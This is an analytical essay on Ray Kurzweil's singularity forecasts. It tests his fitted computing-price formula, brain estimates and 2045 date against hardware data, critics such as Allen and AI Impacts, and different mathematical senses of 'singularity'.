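# Kurzweil's singularity thesis as an argument from historical trends

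## Kurzweil's thesis and its rivals

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which technology, above all artificial intelligence, begins to change the world faster than people can follow. Its best-known advocate is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he stands by the forecasts in his earlier books that computers will reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and that what he calls the Singularity will come around 2045.

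Kurzweil bases his dates for the singularity on charts of how fast computers and other information technologies improve. He has studied these trends since the 1980s and argues that they follow curves regular enough to extend for decades. Other writers reach a similar conclusion without charts, by asking what a machine would do once it could design machines better than people can. The two arguments need different evidence, but people often confuse them because they share a name.

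### From timing inventions to dating the Singularity

Kurzweil started working with computers in 1960, at twelve, when he began collecting surplus parts on Canal Street in Manhattan. He later invented systems for recognising text and speech and for synthesising music. He holds the US National Medal of Technology and Innovation and works at Google as a principal researcher and "AI Visionary". *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he also became an adviser to Subsense, a company that hopes to connect brains to computers using nanoparticles taken in through the nose.

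Kurzweil began forecasting to time his inventions. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he recalls concluding in the 1970s that most inventions fail because of bad timing, even when the engineers can get them to work. An inventor has to design for the components and market that will exist when the product is ready, so he modeled how processors, memory and communications were improving. In the 1980s he ran the models out to 2020 and beyond. He ended his first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, by predicting that machine intelligence would become indistinguishable from human intelligence in the first half of the twenty-first century. But a good record over one product cycle does not by itself support a forecast over forty years.

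Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life once human and machine thought have blurred into each other. His forecast of human-level AI by 2029 dates from this book. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) sets out the principle that he thinks explains all his curves. He argues that an evolutionary process uses the methods it produced at one stage to create the next, so its progress speeds up. He regards technology as such a process, one that continues biological evolution by other means. He adds a second feedback, in which people put more resources into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and the growth rate itself rises. The essay defines the Singularity as change so fast and profound that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history".

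*The Singularity Is Near* gave the thesis its full form and a timetable. Kurzweil expected supercomputers with enough power to emulate human intelligence by 2010 and adequate software models of it by the mid-2020s. He predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must convince a judge through conversation that it is a person, by the end of the 2020s. He now defined the Singularity as a future period in which rapid technological change would transform human life irreversibly. He held that growth rates would stay finite, but that the change would look like a break to people who had not enhanced their minds.

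By 2024, Kurzweil was defining the Singularity as the event in which people merge with AI, when nanotechnology connects the brain to "virtual neurons in the cloud" and gives each person millions of times the computing power of their biological brain. Merging was already a theme of his earlier texts, but they defined the Singularity by the speed of change. The newer definition is easier to check, because we can observe whether people have connected their brains to machines in this way by 2045, whereas it is hard to say what would count as a rupture in history.

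Kurzweil has not changed his dates. He calculates 2045 from the projected growth of computing power relative to that of human brains, and when asked about it in a interview on the 2024 book for the radio programme Science Friday, he said, "I'm sticking with that prediction." He added that machines would probably be early for the 2029 date. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, an undated write-up of a podcast interview, reports that he repeated 2029, compared with Elon Musk's guess of 2026, this time for "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, usually understood as a system that can match people across most kinds of mental work. This is a broader achievement than passing a Turing test, so the event he predicts for 2029 has changed even though the year has not. His remarks in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) repeat the theme of exponential expansion but give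 no year for it.

### Where the word came from

The term "singularity" predates Kurzweil's use of it. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a memorial article on John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, and recalled a conversation they had about the accelerating progress of technology. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue as we know it. Kurzweil quotes the remark and finds two ideas in it, acceleration and singularity. He takes acceleration to mean that progress is exponential, which goes further than von Neumann did, since curves can accelerate without being exponential. The remark also contains no reference to intelligent machines.

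In a 1965 paper, the British statistician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" without relying on any record of past growth. He considered an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones. Good concluded that the resulting explosion would leave human intelligence far behind.

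Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, linked the word "singularity" to intelligent machines. He wrote of a "technological singularity" in *Omni* magazine in 1983, used the idea in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* in 1986, and gave it its best-known statement in a paper for a NASA-organised symposium in 1993. Vinge argued that once something more intelligent than people drives progress, progress will go much faster and will include the creation of still more intelligent entities at still shorter intervals. He was most interested in the effect on foresight. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) quotes his description of "the point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Kurzweil had adopted the word by 2001, along with a claim about unpredictability that fits poorly with a timetable.

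### Three schools under one name

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and a founder of the field of AI alignment, complained that people were treating distinct ideas about the singularity as one. His short essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog sorted these ideas into three schools, each with a fairly modest core claim and a strong claim.

He put Kurzweil in the school of *accelerating change*. Its core claim is that people expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes, but technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much is coming. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so one can predict with fair precision when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

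Vinge represents the *event horizon* view, named after the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer can see nothing. Human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far. The core claim is that technology will soon improve on those brains, and the future will then differ in kind from the present. The strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To know where it would move, you would have to play at its level.

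The *intelligence explosion* school is that of Good and Yudkowsky. Its core claim is that intelligence has always been the source of technology, so a technology that makes minds smarter creates a feedback loop in which the smarter minds can work on the next round of improvement. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, which Yudkowsky compares to a nuclear chain reaction. If the average were 0.9, the first improvement would lead to a total of about ten before the process died out. If it were 1.1, each round would be larger than the last. In that case, on Yudkowsky's account, intelligence rises rapidly to far beyond the human level before it meets physical limits, though not necessarily along a smooth curve.

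Yudkowsky thinks the three schools' core claims support each other but their strong claims tend to contradict each other. Kurzweil draws on all three schools. He quotes Vinge and Good at length in his 2005 book, and his own list of principles includes machines that improve their own design in a cycle too fast for unaided people. In Good's argument this cycle starts the intelligence explosion, whereas Kurzweil uses it to answer the objection that progress cannot keep accelerating once people can no longer keep up. He replies that nonbiological intelligence will take over and "enable the trend to continue", so in his argument self-improvement extends an existing trend. He finds it difficult to look past the event horizon but thinks people can still say meaningful things about what lies beyond it.

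People have since used the word "singularity" more loosely. Kahn collects statements from 2026 in which Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic all say that the singularity has begun, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind places humanity in its "foothills". The founders of Stripe, a payments company, told their investors much the same, citing a more than doubling of new incorporations through one of its services and a 50 per cent rise in sign-ups in a year. These figures are relevant to the core claim of accelerating change, but they cover only one part of the economy over a short time and do not show whether machines are designing better machines. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes the technology executive Robert Szczerba, who sees "no evidence that machines have entered a runaway cycle", and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who objects that the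 executives have not defined their terms.

### Exponential growth and the logarithmic chart

Kurzweil's own version is much more definite, because it rests on a particular kind of growth. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by a constant factor in each unit of time, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. If it starts at N₀ and has a doubling time of d years, then after t years it has reached

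N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d).

Suppose a fixed sum of money buys one unit of computing power today, and the computing power it buys doubles every two years. It then doubles five times each decade, growing by a factor of 32.

| Year | Computing power | Height on an ordinary chart (year 30 = 100%) | Height on a logarithmic chart (powers of ten) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.003% | 0 |
| 10 | 32 | 0.1% | 1.5 |
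| 20 | 1,024 | 3.1% | 3.0 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 100% | 4.5 |

On an ordinary chart, steady exponential growth over thirty years looks nearly flat for the first twenty years and rises steeply in the last ten. A logarithmic chart gives equal space to equal multiplication, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as the distance from 10 to 100. Each decade then adds the same height, the points lie on a straight line, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time.

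Kurzweil uses the contrast to explain why people are slow to notice exponential growth. In a parable from the 2005 book, the owner of a lake goes on holiday when lily pads cover less than 1 per cent of the water. He returns to find the lake covered, because seven doublings multiply the pads by 128. Kurzweil also says that the world is reaching the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. The growth itself does not change at the knee, which does not appear on a logarithmic chart. On an ordinary chart, its position depends on where the axis ends. If the chart in the example above ended at year 20, the knee would appear ten years earlier.

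A line that curves upward on a logarithmic chart means that the doubling time is getting shorter. Kurzweil reported such a curve in 2001, after plotting the speed per 1,000 dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by the time he wrote. He called this double exponential growth. The line on his later chart, which runs from 1939 to 2023, is roughly straight, and on Science Friday he called it "absolutely straight".

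Kurzweil writes in his 2024 book that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005. That is between 13 and 14 doublings in about eighteen years, or one every sixteen months. If the one-year doubling time of 2001 had held, the factor would have been about 262,000. The growth is still enormous and roughly exponential, but these figures give no sign that the doubling time kept shrinking.

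### Trend and mechanism

A straight line on such a chart is a trend, meaning a regularity in past data stated without an account of what produces it. A mechanism is an account of the parts and causes that produce a regularity, from which one can say when it would change. If someone heats a pan of water and reads a thermometer every minute, the readings might be 20 degrees, then 30, and so on up to 90. Extending them gives a correct forecast of 100 degrees a minute later and a wrong forecast of 150 degrees five minutes after that. The readings alone don't reveal the boiling point, but anyone who knows how water boils can say in advance that the temperature will stop near 100, because the heat will go into making steam.

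Kurzweil offers price charts that record a trend, and he also proposes a cause for it. Information technologies get exponentially cheaper, he writes in his 2024 book, because "each advance makes it easier to design the next stage of their own evolution". If that is correct, it helps to explain why growth continued as engineers moved from relays to transistors to integrated circuits, and it gives some reason to expect more. But the claim leaves open how strong the feedback is and what would weaken it, and cheap computation is not the same as intelligence. It is therefore unclear how much of the conclusion that a Singularity is coming, and coming around 2045, rests on past curves and how much on an account of causes.

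## The argument premise by premise, and the year 2045

Kurzweil's case combines measurements, projections, claims about causes and one stipulation. The version below draws on his 2001 essay and his 2005 book.

1. The computing power that a fixed sum buys has grown faster than exponentially since about 1900. (Observation.)
2. It will keep growing along the same curve through the first half of this century. (Extrapolation.)
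3. A human brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second. (Observation, though an indirect one, since Kurzweil multiplies several rough figures to get it.)
4. The software of intelligence will arrive in time to use the cheap hardware, because researchers will reverse-engineer the brain. (Partly extrapolation, from trends in brain scanning, and partly a causal claim, that better scans lead to working models.)
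5. Machines that reach the human level will soon go far beyond it. (Causal claim.)
6. When the new computing power that people build in one year is a billion times that of all human brains, the Singularity has come. (Definition.)

Kurzweil derives the year 2045 from hardware alone. He extends the price curve, compares it with the capacity of human brains, and looks for the year in which the ratio passes a chosen number. The claims about software and about machines overtaking people only explain why that year should matter. Kurzweil accepts that he needs these claims, and in the 2001 essay he calls hardware capacity "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level ability.

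### The fitted curve

Kurzweil condenses the twentieth-century record of computing into one formula, which he repeats in an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005):

log10 S = 6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00.

S is the number of calculations per second that 1,000 dollars buys, in constant money, and log10 S is the power of ten that gives S. In 1900 the exponent on the bracket is zero, so the first term is 6 and log10 S is 6 − 11, or −5. A thousand dollars then bought about one calculation every 28 hours. The first term grows 3.4-fold each century and reaches 20.40 in 2000. This growth is exponential, and the term is part of an exponent of ten, so S grows double exponentially.

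| Year | S (calculations per second per 1,000 dollars) | Growth that year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10^−5 | 1.2-fold | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 10^0.1 | 1.4-fold | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 10^9.4 | 1.8-fold | 14 months |
| 2023 | 10^16.0 | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
| 2045 | 10^24.4 | 2.7-fold | 8 months |
| 2049 | 10^26.2 | 2.8-fold | 8 months |

Kurzweil offers differential equations that lead to a curve of this general shape, but they do not determine the constants. He chose 6.00, 20.40 and 11.00 to match the machines on his chart, then extended the curve about fifty years past the last machine.

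The curve grows 2.68-fold in 2044, 2.71-fold in 2045 and 2.74-fold in 2046, with no sudden change. Nobody could identify the year of the Singularity from the formula alone, so the date has to come from what Kurzweil compares the curve with.

### How much computing is a brain?

He compares it with brains. In 2001 he assumed 100 billion neurons, with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at each connection. The product is 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, which he called conservatively high. In the 2005 appendix he uses 10^16, his estimate for a "functional simulation", which reproduces what each region of the brain does without copying every cell. He estimates that simulating the important nonlinear behaviour of every neuron and connection would take about 10^19, because he allows a thousand calculations for each event at a connection. For the whole human race he multiplies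 10^16 by ten billion people and gets 10^26.

These figures are rough, and Kurzweil says that even an error of several orders of magnitude would move his dates by only a few years. That is fair on his formula, which has a thousand dollars buying 10^16 calculations per second in 2023 and 10^19 in 2031. If the brain needs a thousand times more computation than he estimates, the milestone would come eight years later. But the delay is short only because the formula assumes such fast growth. If computing power per dollar doubles every sixteen months, the rate Kurzweil gives in his 2024 book, the same error would delay the milestone by thirteen years.

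Kurzweil has since lowered the estimate, or at least described it differently, without changing his forecast of 2029. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he said he had figured that matching people would take "about a trillion calculations per second". Taken literally, this is 10^12, ten thousand times less than the 2005 estimate. He had just been quoting figures per dollar, so he may have meant a trillion per second for each dollar, or 10^15 for 1,000 dollars. That is still ten times less than his 2005 milestone of 10^16 per 1,000 dollars.

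These numbers all come from counting events at the connections between neurons and treating each event as one or more calculations. A computer that performs 10^16 calculations per second has a brain's capacity in this sense, but its program determines whether it can do anything a brain does.

### How the billionfold threshold gives 2045

*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, reconstructs the calculation behind the 2005 book's date of 2045. Kurzweil expects 1,000 dollars to buy about 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s. The world was already spending more than 100 billion dollars a year on computation, and he expects that to reach at least a trillion by 2030. A trillion dollars is a billion lots of 1,000 dollars, so people would then be adding at least 10^26 calculations per second every year, as much as all living human brains perform.

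Kurzweil does not call this the Singularity, because he thinks it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. He dates the Singularity to the mid-2040s, when he expects 1,000 dollars to buy 10^26 calculations per second. A trillion dollars would then buy 10^35, a billion times the capacity of the human race, and he counts this as a profound and disruptive transformation.

The formula falls slightly short of this. It gives 10^24.4 calculations per second for 1,000 dollars in 2045, and both the 2001 essay and the 2005 appendix put 10^26 at about 2049. A trillion dollars spent in 2045 would buy 24 million times the computing power of all human brains, about a fortieth of the threshold. Reaching the threshold that year would take some 40 trillion dollars of spending on computation; otherwise the Singularity moves to 2049. Four years is a small discrepancy in a forecast spanning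 forty years, and "mid-2040s" was only approximate.

The choice of a billion matters much more. If we keep the formula and the trillion dollars a year and change only the threshold, the date moves across three decades:

| New computing built in a year, relative to all human brains | Year on Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|
| Equal | 2026 |
| A thousand times | 2034 |
| A million times | 2042 |
| A billion times | 2049 |
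| A trillion times | 2055 |

AI Impacts finds no reason to expect a particular event at a billion. The number might serve as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should already have happened. But if machines think as well as people, adding another human race's worth of thought every year would surely be disruptive too, and Kurzweil expects that in the early 2030s. He has in effect chosen a level so high that few would deny its importance, which is a reasonable way to make sure the change is big enough but gives little indication of when it will come.

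AI Impacts also objects that Kurzweil counts only the hardware produced in a year, when he should count all the hardware in use. It considers the difference minor if computers last only a few years. The formula supports this, since if a dollar buys 2.7 times as much computing power each year and spending is steady, the newest year's machines provide more than 60 per cent of the total. A more serious problem is that the threshold equates computing power with intelligence. Running ten thousand copies of a chess program takes ten thousand times the computing power of running one, but doesn't add any ability beyond playing chess.

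### The formula against real hardware

Kurzweil published the formula in 2001, so the years since are a fair test of it. The result depends on what counts as a calculation. For the twentieth century he used the general speed of calculators and computers. He explains in the 2001 essay that his figures from 2000 onward assume the simple calculations a neural network performs at each connection, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor. The closest modern equivalent, and the most favorable to the formula, is the low-precision arithmetic of AI chips, which multiply and add numbers only 8 or 16 binary digits (bits) long.

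The chart in Kurzweil's 2024 book shows how many "computations" per second the best machine available at each date performed per constant 2023 dollar. He gave the last point as 135 billion on Science Friday. In *AI escape velocity*, a 2024 conversation with the venture capital firm Bessemer, he gave it as 130 billion and said the machine was a Google computer. At 135 billion per dollar, 1,000 dollars buys about 1.35 × 10^14 calculations per second, whereas the formula gives 1.1 × 10^16 for 2023. In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, Kurzweil added a newer Nvidia chip at half a trillion calculations per second. If that is also a figure per dollar, it is still only about one-twentieth of the formula's value for 2023.

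Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on computing and AI, uses a more exact measure. It multiplies each AI chip's peak number of operations per second by the number of bits in each value the chip handles, so a 16-bit operation counts twice as much as an 8-bit one. It averages the results over all the chips that companies bought in each quarter. Epoch AI finds that, by this measure, a dollar bought 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 by the end of 2025. Dividing these figures by eight converts them to 8-bit operations, which we can compare with Kurzweil's figures.

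| Hardware | What it counts | Per 1,000 dollars | Formula | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's chart, 2023 | "Computations", best machine | 1.35 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^16 | about 80-fold |
| Epoch AI, early 2023 | 8-bit operations, average purchase | 7 × 10^13 | 1.1 × 10^16 | about 150-fold |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | 8-bit operations, average purchase | 1.75 × 10^14 | 1.0 × 10^17 | about 570-fold |
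| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | 8-bit operations, best chip (Google's TPU v6e) | 4.5 × 10^14 | 1.0 × 10^17 | about 220-fold |

Inflation explains a little of the gap. If the formula uses dollars from about 2000, each was worth nearly two of today's, and adjusting for this reduces the shortfalls to a bit more than half their size. Other features of the data favour Kurzweil. Epoch AI uses peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach, and it prices Google's chips at what Google pays to have them made, well below what an outside buyer would pay.

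An 80-fold error corresponds to only six years on a curve this steep, since the formula gives 2017 for the level that Kurzweil's last point reached in 2023. By that standard, a forecast over more than two decades was fairly accurate. But the gap is growing. The 11,200-fold gain since 2005 implies that a dollar bought about 12 million calculations per second that year, a quarter of what the formula gives, so most of the shortfall has opened up since then.

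The reason is that growth has been slower than the formula predicts. The formula gives a doubling time of about eleven months in 2023 and less after that. Epoch AI finds growth of 49 per cent a year between 2023 and 2025, which is a doubling time of 1.7 years (90 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3 years). Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives a doubling time of 2.1 years for operations per dollar on graphics processors used for machine learning.

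Kurzweil could reply that three years is too short to judge because progress comes in spurts. In the Epoch AI data, performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. He could add that all these chips belong to one paradigm, his word for a single technical approach such as integrated circuits, and that a paradigm slows down before the next one takes over. But his own doubling time of sixteen months covers the whole period from 2005 to 2023 and is longer than the fourteen months the formula gives for 2000.

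The slower growth would delay Kurzweil's billionfold threshold by decades. If we start from the last point on his curve and assume price-performance doubles every sixteen months and spending stays at a trillion dollars a year, we reach the threshold around 2075. At the Epoch AI rate, we reach it around 2090. These dates are no better as forecasts than his, since they also extend a curve, but they show how much of the case for 2045 depended on the doubling time continuing to shrink.

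Kurzweil's newer definition, in which people merge with AI, requires that each person can have millions of times the computing power of a brain by 2045. With a doubling every sixteen months, 1,000 dollars in 2045 would buy about 10^19 calculations per second, roughly a thousand brains at the 2005 estimate. A millionfold extension would therefore cost about 800,000 dollars per person. If a brain needs only the trillion calculations per second he mentioned on Science Friday, the same extension would cost about 80 dollars. At this slower rate of doubling, the new version of the forecast can hold only if the brain estimate is much lower than the one he started with.

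### Allen's complexity brake

As early as 2001, Kurzweil thought most people would accept that the hardware would be available. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he said that whether "we will have the software" was "more controversial". He proposed getting the software by copying the brain. Researchers could slice a frozen brain and scan it layer by layer, or improve the scanners that image living brains from outside. He thought the most practical way to capture every important detail would be to send billions of robots the size of blood cells through the brain's capillaries. He expected this technology to be workable by 2030, a year after the date he predicted for a machine to match people.

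Kurzweil relied on more trends to argue that the software would be ready on time. According to AI Impacts, he claims in the 2005 book that the resolution of brain scanning and the size of the databases that hold the scans double every year, and that working models follow soon after the data. AI Impacts points out that this argument gives no way to convert progress in understanding into years. Even if the data doubles every year, the number of doublings needed to understand a brain is unknown.

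Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and later founded a brain research institute in Seattle, attacked this premise in 2011. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an article for MIT Technology Review, he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that faster computers would not be enough without much better software, and that writing this software would first require a scientific understanding of how human thought works. They did not expect this understanding to grow exponentially. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they usually need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it, so each further step is harder. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake". They thought AI research had run into something similar, since programs that did well at a narrow task, such as chess, could not apply their skill to other tasks, even other games.

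Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that month, in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He argued that the brain is less complicated than it looks. With its repetitions compressed, the human genome contains about 50 million bytes of design information, and roughly half of that concerns the brain. A brain with trillions of connections must therefore repeat a modest number of patterns. He also said that one can reproduce what an organ does without modeling every part of it. For example, an artificial pancreas can regulate insulin without simulating each component of each cell. Finally, he denied that software lags behind hardware. One standard planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold gain. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

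He had given a similar answer before. In replies to critics reproduced on the web page *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, he pointed to gains in software efficiency and called brain reverse-engineering an "effective game plan".

The genome argument is weaker than it looks because it limits only the length of the instructions for growing a brain, and short instructions can still be very hard to understand. The genome also needs a cell and a body to carry out those instructions, and a brain then spends years learning, so the instructions leave out much of what an adult brain contains. The planning problem is a better example for Kurzweil because it shows that algorithms can improve even faster than chips. But people could already state that problem exactly and check any answer to it, while Allen and Greaves were asking about a problem that nobody knew how to state.

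### Trained networks instead of copied brains

Neither side described how AI would actually advance. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In the basic method that Kurzweil describes in his 2024 book, a programmer sets the strengths at random, runs the network on an example, compares its output with the right answer, and changes the strengths slightly so that the output comes closer. After enough examples, the network also gets new cases right. The programmer does not have to know how to solve the problem, which Kurzweil lists among the method's key advantages.

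The idea is older than Kurzweil's forecasts. He recalls visiting Frank Rosenblatt at Cornell in 1964 to see the Perceptron, a one-layer neural network that recognised printed letters but failed when their size or font changed. Rosenblatt told him that adding layers would fix this, but had not yet tried it. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a one-layer network cannot perform certain tasks, such as telling whether a drawn shape is in one piece, and most of the funding for neural networks disappeared. Networks with many layers became practical only in the 2010s. Kurzweil calculates that the computing power a dollar buys grew 2.8 billion-fold between 1969 and 2016.

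This history counts against Allen and Greaves's main point, that a science of cognition had to come first. Language models learned to write essays and computer programs without one. The same history also removes the support Kurzweil gave for his own premise. The networks borrow the general idea of units with weighted connections from the brain, but nobody got their abilities by scanning a brain and copying its algorithms, so the doubling of scan resolution turned out to have no bearing on the date.

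Kurzweil deserves some credit, though. In the 2001 essay he also proposed to "evolve and train" systems built from neural networks, and he predicted that by the 2010s computers would read and understand documents on their own, and that people could then have them read all the world's literature. This recognisably describes how companies now train language models. But he thought the brain was a more promising source of software, and he based his timing on it.

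If we replace his premise with the one that history suggests, that cheap computing and plenty of data let people train software they could not have written, hardware becomes more important than he claimed, because it helps produce the program as well as run it. But we can no longer use the brain estimate to work out how much hardware is enough. The estimate of 10^16 calculations per second is a rate for running a mind. Training takes a total amount of computation, spread over weeks or months, and we can't derive that total from the count of neurons and connections.

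Data can also run short. Kurzweil told Bessemer in 2024, "I think we have the calculations. We don't have the data." If he is right, a chart of computing prices could not predict when human-level AI will arrive, because computing was no longer the limit. The date of the Singularity would depend on when people find better data or learn to manage with less, and Kurzweil offers no historical trend for either.

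Trained networks do support his next premise, that machines will soon go beyond the human level. His main reason in 2001 was that machines can share what they learn. His team spent years teaching one computer to recognise speech, and anyone could then load the finished patterns in seconds. Companies now train a model once and run as many copies as they have chips for. Kurzweil added that computers are faster than neurons and remember perfectly, and he expected machines to improve their own design. AI Impacts cautions, however, that being better in some respects does not make machines better overall. A machine with a perfect memory may still be worse than a person at judging which problem to work on.

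### Where the 2029 forecast stands

Kurzweil says he got 2029 from the same price chart. On Science Friday he said he worked out when people would have the trillion calculations per second he thought necessary, and that "we're right on that track". If he meant a trillion per dollar, the hardware is close to schedule. Reaching a trillion from 135 billion in 2023 takes just under three doublings, which would end in 2027 at sixteen months each and in 2028 at the Epoch AI rate. If he meant a trillion in total, a single chip passed that level long ago, and the chart is no reason to choose 2029.

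Other forecasts have moved closer to Kurzweil's. He recalls that when he made his in 1999, Stanford held a conference at which the experts' average estimate was a hundred years. A 2018 survey he cites still gave about 2060. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the consensus was in the 2040s or 2050s while he was drafting his 2024 book, and by May 2022 it matched his date. These forecasters changed their minds after seeing what language models could do, so their agreement supports his date more than his method. Progress in software has also been much less smooth than the price curve. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an AI expert at MIT, thought that machines able to describe the contents of a picture were at least two decades away, but Google presented one the next month.

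Whether the forecast has already come true depends on the rules of the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950 without saying how long the conversation should last or who should judge it. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. When Jones and Bergen instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a human character, the judges chose it as the person 73 per cent of the time.

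In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, $20,000 that a computer would pass a harder version of the Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must also rank it at least as human as most of its human rivals. Two hours give the judges far more time than five minutes to probe for common sense and a consistent memory of the conversation. Kurzweil points out that a machine that instantly solved any mathematical problem would reveal that it was not human, so it would have to hide much of what it can do. He told Bessemer that he would not regard the test as passed until most people agreed that it had been, and that he expected this agreement to begin in 2025.

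## What a singularity is, and which growth equations contain one

Kurzweil derives the date 2045 from a price curve that rises smoothly through that year and beyond. In a 2001 essay, he defines the Singularity as a rupture in human history but acknowledges that, mathematically, "there is no discontinuity, no rupture". These claims are consistent, because a smooth curve can have abrupt effects. Other writers, however, use "singularity" for curves that do jump or go to infinity, and evidence for one kind of singularity may not be evidence for another.

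### What the word can mean

Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) lists nine meanings of "singularity". In mathematics, a function has a singularity where it stops having a finite, well-defined value. Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* gives the example of 1/(1 − t), which equals 1 when t is 0, 10 when t is 0.9 and 100 when t is 0.99, and has no value when t is 1. If t is time, this is hyperbolic growth, and t = 1 is its finite-time singularity. An exponential such as 2^t has no such singularity, because it is finite at every time t. Sandberg found few people, if any, who expect real progress to become infinite.

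A discontinuity is a break from the earlier path, and it doesn't require any quantity to become infinite. The level of a quantity may jump, as it would if a dollar bought a thousand times more computing power on Tuesday than on Monday. Or the growth rate may change permanently without a jump in level, which looks like a bend between two straight lines on a logarithmic chart. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, cite the Industrial Revolution, which raised the world's growth rate from near zero to over 2 per cent a year. The economist Robin Hanson fitted several such changes to estimates of world output over the last two million years. According to Sandberg, Hanson's best fit has output doubling every 224,000 years in the hunting era, every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Output grew more than a hundred times as fast in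 each new era as in the one before, but growth within each era was exponential.

Growth can pass an important threshold without any break in the curve. Kurzweil (2006) explains the Singularity this way in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, a reply to the writer Kevin Kelly. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three years, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 80 million in the same amount of time, and the world changed. Kurzweil points out that the two periods look identical on a logarithmic chart. Growth doesn't even have to accelerate to cross such a threshold. Sandberg describes a model in which machine intelligence grows by the same amount every year. People pay little attention while it is far below their own, and then it passes through the fairly narrow range of human ability and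 exceeds it. Vinge likewise said that computers would be as smart as humans, "but only briefly".

Vinge's main concern was the limit to prediction, and Kurzweil says in his reply to Kelly that his metaphor refers to this limit. Matter at the event horizon of a black hole is dense enough that an outsider has trouble seeing past it, but it is not infinitely dense. Forecasting can also fail where nothing is growing fast. Sandberg cites a model by Kay Hamacher in which buyers and sellers repeatedly adjust the price and quantity of a product. For some supply and demand curves, the price moves chaotically, and a tiny uncertainty about today's market grows until it makes any forecast useless.

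The philosopher David Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) distinguishes three senses of the word. In a loose sense, it refers to ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In a very strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers uses a moderate sense, which he considers the core one. It refers to Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, whether or not anything becomes infinite. Kurzweil's 2001 definition belongs to the loose sense, so a chart of accelerating technology could support it without giving any reason to believe in Good's process.

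To illustrate the strict sense, Chalmers describes a "speed explosion". Suppose computers are designed by programs running on them, and these designers need two years of their own working time to double the computers' speed. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to four years, by which time the speed has doubled infinitely often. If each generation of machines is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes every finite level by the same date. The growth is exponential in the designers' working time and hyperbolic only in calendar time. Chalmers does not expect this to happen literally, because the laws of physics limit speed and energy, but he thinks such a process might push machines as far as those laws allow.

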